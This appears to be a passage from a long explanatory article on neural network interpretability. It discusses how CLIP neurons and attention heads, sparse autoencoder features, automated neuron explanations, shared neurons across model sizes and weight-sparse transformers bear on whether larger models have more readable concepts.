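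Some heads had no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggested that these might be incoherent, deal with something missing from the pool of descriptions, or make sense only together with other heads. The pool also favoured certain findings, because the team had asked ChatGPT for extra descriptions of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours. The method also doesn't transfer directly to every vision transformer. According to *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), the simple sum doesn't hold for designs that restrict attention to windows or grids.

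### What neurons contribute through later heads

Feed-forward neurons have almost no direct effect on the output, but they might still matter by changing what later attention heads pass on. Removing one neuron doesn't reveal this indirect effect, because many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept and the others compensate.

This is why Gandelsman and colleagues, in their 2024 study of neurons, followed only the route through later attention heads. For neuron $n$ and picture $I$, this "second-order effect" is

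$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,a_i^{h}(I)\;\big(P\,W^{h}\,w_n\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to that position, $w_n$ is the direction in which the neuron writes and $W^h$ is the head's own matrix. The sum runs over all heads in later layers. Only $p_i$ and $a_i^h$ depend on the picture.

In ViT-B/32, each neuron's effect was large for less than 2% of pictures, and a single direction in the shared space could replace that effect with almost no loss of accuracy. But these directions often mixed unrelated concepts, so a neuron with a single direction could still have several meanings. One neuron's list of matching words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its longer descriptions included pinstriped suits and a bullmastiff's neck folds. Another neuron's list was more coherent, with "snowy", "frost"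 and "advent".

The researchers needed about 128 words or descriptions per neuron to come close to the original accuracy. Even a neuron with one meaning might need that many, because any direction in a space of several hundred dimensions may take many words to specify. The misleading pictures that the team generated from these lists are better evidence that neurons have many meanings. They fooled CLIP in 5% to 23% of cases, depending on the pair of categories, compared with at most about 1% with random neurons.

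*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* reports similar measurements for two of OpenAI's ResNets. A neuron in the final layer contributes to the output through the heads of the attention-pooling layer, and each head sends that contribution in a different direction. The study replaced every neuron's contribution with its best approximation using one or more directions, then measured ImageNet accuracy.

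| Directions allowed per neuron | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three | 69.7% | 73.3% |

Using one direction for each pair of neuron and head lost no accuracy. This follows from the arithmetic, because a head multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed list of numbers. The accuracy lost by using one direction for each whole neuron is more informative, because it shows that one neuron can push the output in different directions depending on which head passes on its activation.

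Limiting each neuron's effects to one direction loses 3.8 points in RN50x16 and 2.9 in RN50x64, so the larger model's neurons have slightly more uniform effects. This is one of the few comparisons of neurons between CLIP models of different sizes trained on the same data, and the result weakly supports Olah's prediction. But the difference is small, and a neuron whose effects all lie in one direction may still represent both ships and cars.

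### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of directions from the network's activations, whereas the methods above start from parts the network already has. Researchers used sparse autoencoders on language models before many applied them to CLIP.

The autoencoder takes a vector of activations $v$ and calculates a longer list of numbers, most of which should be zero. It then tries to rebuild $v$ from that list:

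$$\phi(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^{T}\,\phi(v) + b$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and the matching entry of $\phi(v)$ gives its strength in the picture. In the simplest version, training minimizes

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^{2} + \lambda\,\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding $v$. The right-hand term adds up the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much they cost.

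The toy network from earlier stores snakes as (0.5, 0.87) across two neurons. An autoencoder whose directions are the two neurons needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. One with a direction of length one pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs a single strength of 1. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 0.137 and 0.1. Training therefore favours the snake direction without needing any snake labels.

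Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest strengths, for example an average of 20 per picture. A Matryoshka autoencoder is also trained to rebuild the vector from smaller parts of its list, which encourages it to learn broad concepts as well as narrow ones.

### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, wanted to compare learned directions with a network's original entries on one scale. Their monosemanticity score measures how alike the pictures are that activate a neuron or direction. They rescale its activations to run from 0 to 1 and give each pair of pictures a weight equal to the product of their activations. The score is the weighted average similarity:

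$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

Here $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation for picture $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of two pictures according to a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but the reported scores fit the version above. Otherwise a direction that responds to few pictures could never score close to 1.)

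Suppose two photographs of koalas have a similarity of 0.8, and a photograph of a bus has a similarity of 0.1 with the first koala and 0 with the second. A direction with activations of 1 and 0.5 for the koalas and 0 for the bus scores 0.8. A neuron with activations of 0.6 and 0.5 for the koalas and 0.4 for the bus scores about 0.36, close to 0.3, the unweighted average of the three similarities.

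To check the score against people's judgements, the researchers showed 71 participants pairs of picture sets and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time on average. Agreement was little better than chance when the two sets' scores were within 0.1, and above 90% when the scores differed most.

### Learned directions compared with the original entries

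Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on the version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The table gives their results on the model's output vector for Matryoshka autoencoders that keep about 20 directions per image. The last column gives the share of the variation in the original vectors that the autoencoder rebuilds.

| What they scored | Average score | Highest score | Variation rebuilt |
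|---|---|---|---|
| 768 original entries | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 768 learned directions | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 1,536 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 71.6% |
| 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| 6,144 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 76.0% |
| 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2% |

The learned directions score much higher than the original entries even when there are no more of them, so the gain doesn't come only from having more directions. The average score peaks at about 3,000 directions and then falls, although the number of high-scoring directions keeps growing. The count and the share of high-scoring directions therefore lead to different conclusions, as they do for neurons in wider layers. The highest score is a poor basis for comparison, because a larger set is more likely to include an extreme case, and a direction that responds only to a few nearly identical photographs could score 1.

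The comparison puts the original entries at a disadvantage. Their scores are nearly identical, with an average of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002. These entries are active to some degree for almost every picture, like the neuron with the koalas and the bus, so their scores are close to the average similarity of two random pictures. An entry could respond most strongly to twenty pictures of koalas and still get a low score.

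The experiment shows that the model's output contains directions that are much more coherent than its individual entries. Those entries are not the kind of neuron that Goh and colleagues studied, which passes through ReLU and is inactive for many pictures, so the result doesn't mean that learned directions are 17 times as readable as CLIP's neurons.

The score also works less well for abstract subjects. A direction for Spider-Man would respond to a costume, a comic and the written word "spider". In Gjølbye and colleagues' tests, even a large DINOv2 model failed to connect written words to pictured objects, so such a direction would probably score lower than one for close-ups of koalas, even if people could easily understand it.

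Intervening on the directions gives stronger evidence that they represent concepts. The researchers inserted an autoencoder between CLIP's image encoder and the language model in LLaVA. When they asked for a love poem while raising a direction for pencils, the poem drifted towards pencils. Lowering the directions for knives and laptops eventually removed those objects from descriptions of photographs.

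### What the autoencoders leave unexplained

Increasing the number of directions from 768 to 49,152 raises the share of variation rebuilt by only 11 percentage points, and more than a fifth is still missing. The missing part might be noise, concepts too rare for the autoencoder to learn, or information that can't be represented as a few separate directions. It could also include the concept of San Francisco, because the score would be the same either way.

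Allowing more active directions reduces the error but makes the description longer. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained Matryoshka autoencoders on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, using lists of directions 8, 16 and 32 times as long as the original vector. One version for ViT-L/14, with 6,144 directions, explained more than 99% of the variation in ImageNet pictures. A classifier gave the same answer for the rebuilt vector as for the original 98.7% of the time.

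But on average about 17% of its directions were active, or roughly 1,050 per picture, which is more than the 768 numbers in the vector it was meant to explain. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the weak activations mostly help rebuild the vector and have little meaning of their own. If so, a person could ignore them, but the strong ones alone would not account for everything the model does.

Naming the directions is harder than finding them. The team compared each direction with CLIP's vectors for a vocabulary of words and accepted a name only if it passed further checks. In the autoencoder with 6,144 directions, 140 (about 2%) received names, such as "smile", "trio", "ireland" and "germany". That is far from a readable account of CLIP, though the unnamed directions may still have meaning, because a concept may need a phrase or may be missing from the vocabulary.

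Neither study settles whether larger CLIP models have cleaner concepts. Pach and colleagues also tested a SigLIP model with about 400 million parameters, somewhat more than ViT-L/14's image encoder. Using CLIP ViT-B to measure similarity, they found that the average score for the output vector rose from 0.48 to 0.62 in both models with lists four times the original length. The two models differ in training as well as size, so their equal scores are weak evidence about the effect of size. Depth had a clearer effect in ViT-L/14, where the average score, with similarity measured by DINOv2, was 0.05 after layer 11 and 0.23 near the end.

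### Criticism of the method and newer alternatives

Those scores also depend heavily on the encoder used to compare the pictures. The same original entries of ViT-L/14 score 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP ViT-B. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) attributes this problem to encoders whose vectors all point in similar directions, which makes any two pictures look alike and inflates the score.

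Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable. The main comparison still holds, because learned directions scored higher than the original entries with both judges, and both judges agreed with the participants about equally often.

A more basic worry is that the directions may partly reflect the autoencoder rather than CLIP. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". If two training runs divide the same activations into different concepts, neither list can be the definitive inventory of what CLIP represents. Both lists might still be useful, but a count of concepts from one run would mean little.

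Sparsity may also explain some of the gain. Any direction that is active for only a few similar pictures will score well on a measure of similarity, whether or not the network uses it as a concept. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how interpretable autoencoders are for vision models, cites new work that compares autoencoders with random baselines. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 0.01 to 0.23 comes from what the autoencoder learned about CLIP.

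*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that an autoencoder trained on a small ResNet learned more coherent directions when its training gave extra weight to units that were already coherent. An autoencoder can apparently separate mixed concepts better if some of the network's own units are coherent to begin with.

Another complaint is that autoencoders lose the connection between pictures and words. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that most autoencoders learn only from the image side. It instead builds sparsity into CLIP's training, by expanding the output vectors and requiring most entries to be zero while the model learns to match pictures to captions. The resulting entries were about as interpretable as an autoencoder's directions and worked for both pictures and text, and the model's accuracy remained competitive.

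Zaigrajew and colleagues had partly answered this complaint. They trained some autoencoders on captions and found that these also worked well on pictures, since CLIP puts both in the same space. But *Sparse CLIP* also matters for Olah's prediction, because if a change in training can produce clean entries, then how readable a model's units are depends partly on a design choice. A larger model could have messier units simply because it wasn't trained to keep them sparse.

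*Beyond Semantics* (2026) sorts autoencoder features in several CLIP encoders by "information scope" as well as by meaning, using a measure of how much each feature depends on context. Two features could share the label "dog" but differ in scope, so a person who knew only the label would predict their responses badly.

### Why neuron scores can't settle the prediction

Suppose a model's output has two entries, one for spiders and one for pianos. A spider gives (1, 0) and a piano gives (0, 1). Rotating every image and caption vector by 45 degrees changes the spider's output to (0.71, 0.71) and the piano's to (−0.71, 0.71), so the second entry responds equally to both.

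CLIP compares vectors only by the angles between them, and a rotation leaves those angles unchanged, so the two versions would give identical answers to every question. Both contain the same two concepts, equally well separated, but only one has perfectly readable entries.

Rotating neurons' activations before a ReLU changes which values become zero, so training can lead concepts to line up with individual neurons. This may be why Goh and colleagues could interpret most of the 50 neurons they sampled. But superposition can still mix concepts across these neurons.

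The flat results in the forced-choice experiments could therefore mean that larger networks have no clearer concepts than smaller ones, or that they have clearer concepts but also pack more of them into each neuron. Conversely, a wider network may have more readable neurons only because it needs less superposition, even if its concepts are no clearer.

Measuring directions instead of single neurons doesn't necessarily support Olah's prediction. Colin and colleagues used learned directions, and people still understood CLIP's no better than an ordinary classifier's. Clean concepts are also less useful for checking an AI system if researchers can find them only with a second network that has its own errors. This is a version of Daniel Filan's point that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover.

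A better test would be to train the same kind of autoencoder on RN50, RN50x4 and RN50x64, which were trained on the same data. Researchers would need to match the autoencoders for both error and number of active directions, because a difference in either can make one model look more readable. They would also need several training runs per model to check whether models differ more than runs do. People would then predict how the learned directions respond to new photographs, drawings and written words.

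## Whether larger language models form more abstract features

Several families of language model include models of many sizes with the same design and training text, so researchers can isolate the effect of size better than they have in CLIP. So far, larger language models seem to have more abstract features, but their neurons are harder to explain on average, as Neel Nanda's objection about small transformers would suggest.

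### Scoring explanations of neurons

Two members of the CLIP team, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, later helped to automate the labelling of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model. They gave GPT-4 the passages that most activated each neuron, with the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a passage. The researchers scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

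Suppose a neuron responds equally to horses and mortgages, but GPT-4 explains it as a horse neuron. In a five-word passage that mentions each once, the real activations are 0, 8, 0, 8, 0 and the predicted ones are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The correlation is 0.61. If its activation on the mortgage word were 2 instead of 8, the correlation would be 0.97. A neuron that mixes subjects therefore gets a low score, but so does a neuron with one subject if GPT-4 fails to identify it.

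Most scores were low. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of them (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report in *Automated Interpretability* (2024) that scores fell steeply as the model under study got larger. Scores were also lower in later layers, which OpenAI suggested might explain the method's poor results on larger models. Larger versions of GPT-2 have more layers, so depth may account for part of the drop.

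GPT-4's ability to explain neurons may also limit the scores. More capable explainers scored higher, though the improvement was slow, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. If neurons in larger models represent subtler concepts, the same explainer will do worse on them even if each neuron represents only one. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. On Olah's curve, such neurons belong on the final downward slope and neurons with confused concepts belong in the valley, but a low score could come from either kind.

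One experiment suggests that GPT-4's ability wasn't the only limit on the explanation scores. Bills and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the explainer but searched for directions in the activations that it could explain well, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit. In the layer they tested, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. GPT-4 could therefore explain much of what that layer represents when it was given these directions instead of single neurons. The search selected for directions that were easy to explain, so it may have missed the layer's harder concepts.

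Even a high score is weak evidence that an explanation is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 neurons respond to all the text that fits their explanations and to no other text, and whether changing a neuron affects how the model handles the concept described. By these standards, even the highest-scoring explanations were far from faithful.

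### Neurons that several models share

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why larger models might have both clearer neurons and lower average scores. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues looked for neurons that independently trained models have in common, which they call Rosetta neurons. They ran two models on the same 10 million or so tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart.

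The researchers compared four families of language models, with sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, doubling the total number of neurons gives only about 52% more shared ones.

The most controlled comparison used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. At each size, the researchers compared two models that differed only in their random starting point.

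| Parameters | Neurons | Shared neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Every model in the table had seen 300 billion tokens, so neither the amount nor the kind of training data can explain the trend.

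The researchers also measured each neuron's selectivity, meaning how strongly its output favours a few words over the rest of the vocabulary. Average selectivity rose with model size among the shared neurons but stayed near zero among the others.

They found a similar split in OpenCLIP models ranging from ViT-B/16 to one with 4.4 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with heatmaps, and judged whether the images had a single visual feature in common. As model size increased, a higher percentage of the shared neurons passed this test and a lower percentage of the others did. This is the most direct evidence so far on how size affects neurons in CLIP-type models, although GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. When predicting which new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

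The share of neurons that people can interpret can fall even as the best neurons become clearer. As an invented example, suppose 15% of a small model's neurons are shared, and people can interpret 60% of those and 30% of the rest, or 34.5% overall. In a larger model, 5% are shared, and people can interpret 80% of those and 25% of the rest, or about 28% overall. The larger model would seem clearer to someone who picks out striking neurons but less clear to someone who samples at random. This may partly explain why Olah's impressions were more favourable than the later tests on random units.

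Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as a result of limited capacity. They rank features by importance and give feature $r$ a weight $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly the best neuron for that feature isolates it from the others. They assume that a network with $N$ neurons maximizes

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

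where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further helps less and less. The solution is

$$s_r = \max\!\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1,\;0\right]$$

where the cutoff $r_0$ grows roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$.

If $\beta = 2$ and the cutoff is 1,000, feature 500 has an isolation score of 3, and features beyond the 1,000th have no isolation. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff rises to about 2,000. Feature 500 then scores 15 and feature 1,500 scores 0.8, while feature 3,000 still has no isolation. If a neuron is recognizable in another model only when its feature scores at least 3, the number of shared neurons doubles from 500 to 1,000 while the total number of neurons quadruples.

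The explanation assumes that the number of features a network represents grows at least as fast as its number of neurons, so superposition never goes away. This assumption is wrong if larger networks generally store fewer features in superposition, as Olah thought they sometimes do.

A neuron can be selective without being abstract. In larger Pythia models, shared neurons responded more often to specialized text such as code and mathematics. One neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, used to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in six programming languages, had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. This score combines the share of the JavaScript it found with the share of its picks that were correct. That neuron is very easy to interpret, but its subject is narrow. The vocabulary measure could even count against an abstract neuron if the neuron promotes many different words for the same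 idea.

The image model DINOv3 was an exception, with no steady growth in shared neurons as it got larger. Yet Gjølbye and colleagues had found that larger DINOv3 models were generally better at connecting written words to their meanings. A family of models can apparently become more abstract with size without a steady growth in shared neurons.

### Features that cover pictures and several languages

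CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to both pictures and words. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found similar features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model.

The autoencoders were trained only on text, but some of their features responded to pictures. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active for images of the bridge as well as for descriptions of it. The researchers tried the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature was the most active on average in every one.

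Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active for a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and for division by zero, but not for a misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers set the feature to a high value while the model was processing correct code, the model produced an error message. The feature therefore affects the output as expected if it represents code errors.

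The result shows that Sonnet uses some of the same directions for a subject in text and in pictures. It doesn't show that a model can learn visual concepts from text alone, because Sonnet could already process images before anyone trained an autoencoder on it. The earlier experiment with the text-only GPT-J is more informative on that question.

Few of these features corresponded to single neurons. For 82% of the features checked, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The neurons were also harder to interpret. When Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, explained 100 random neurons and 100 random features and predicted their activations, it did significantly better on the features. Sonnet's concepts are therefore more like CLIP's representation of San Francisco, which the OpenAI team could not find in single neurons, than like CLIP's Spider-Man neuron.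 In Sonnet, the autoencoder found features for particular places in San Francisco, and these were close to the feature for the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes, and Anthropic has not published Sonnet's parameter count. Their earlier work on a one-layer transformer found much shallower features, such as one that predicts biology nouns after the word "the". The contrast fits the idea that larger models form more abstract features, but the two models differ in far more than size. The autoencoder's size also matters, because finding rarer concepts requires a larger one. An autoencoder with too few features could make a model's concepts look less varied than they are.

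Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the biology of a large language model* directly compares Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller, weaker model. It reports that Haiku relies more on circuits that work the same way in every language. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active for each version. They then divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If an English paragraph activates 40 features, its French translation activates 50, and 30 are active in both, the overlap is 30 / 60, or 50%. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

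Overlap was highest in the models' middle layers, and features near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku. This fits the "cheese" and "fromage" example in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*

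The researchers also tested whether Haiku uses the shared features. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and each time suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features found with an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym in the right language, although the synonym features had to be about six times as active as in the original prompt.

This is the best evidence that a larger language model has more abstract features, but it comes from only two models, which differed in capability as well as size. The mix of languages in the training data may matter too. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models with different proportions of English and other languages, and found that the mix affects how they represent several languages. If Haiku learned from relatively more French and Chinese than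 the smaller model did, that might partly explain its greater overlap.

### Larger models designed to be readable

A network's design can also change how size affects interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to trace.

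The OpenAI team gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard, then counted the remaining connections. They took fewer connections to mean a more interpretable circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

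The effect of size depended on what the researchers held fixed. With the same total number of weights, making more of them zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gave smaller circuits and better predictions. For example, if a network has a million nonzero weights, widening it from 10,000 neurons to 40,000 reduces the average number of connections per neuron from 100 to 25. Extra width can therefore make a network easier to interpret if training limits the number of connections.

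The circuit for the quotation-mark task had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the place where the quotation had to close.

Researchers studying a circuit that counts nested brackets predicted an input that would fool the model, much as a typographic attack fools CLIP. The circuit computes a list's depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Longer lists did fool the model, as well as ordinary models of similar ability. Unlike with the attacks on CLIP, the researchers derived this failure from a step-by-step account of the computation.

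*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. This was not true of the ordinary models it tested, including a 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

All these models are small, and their concepts, such as the depth of a list, are simple. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the team doesn't expect them to match the most capable systems. They also acknowledged that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, even if the models use few connections.
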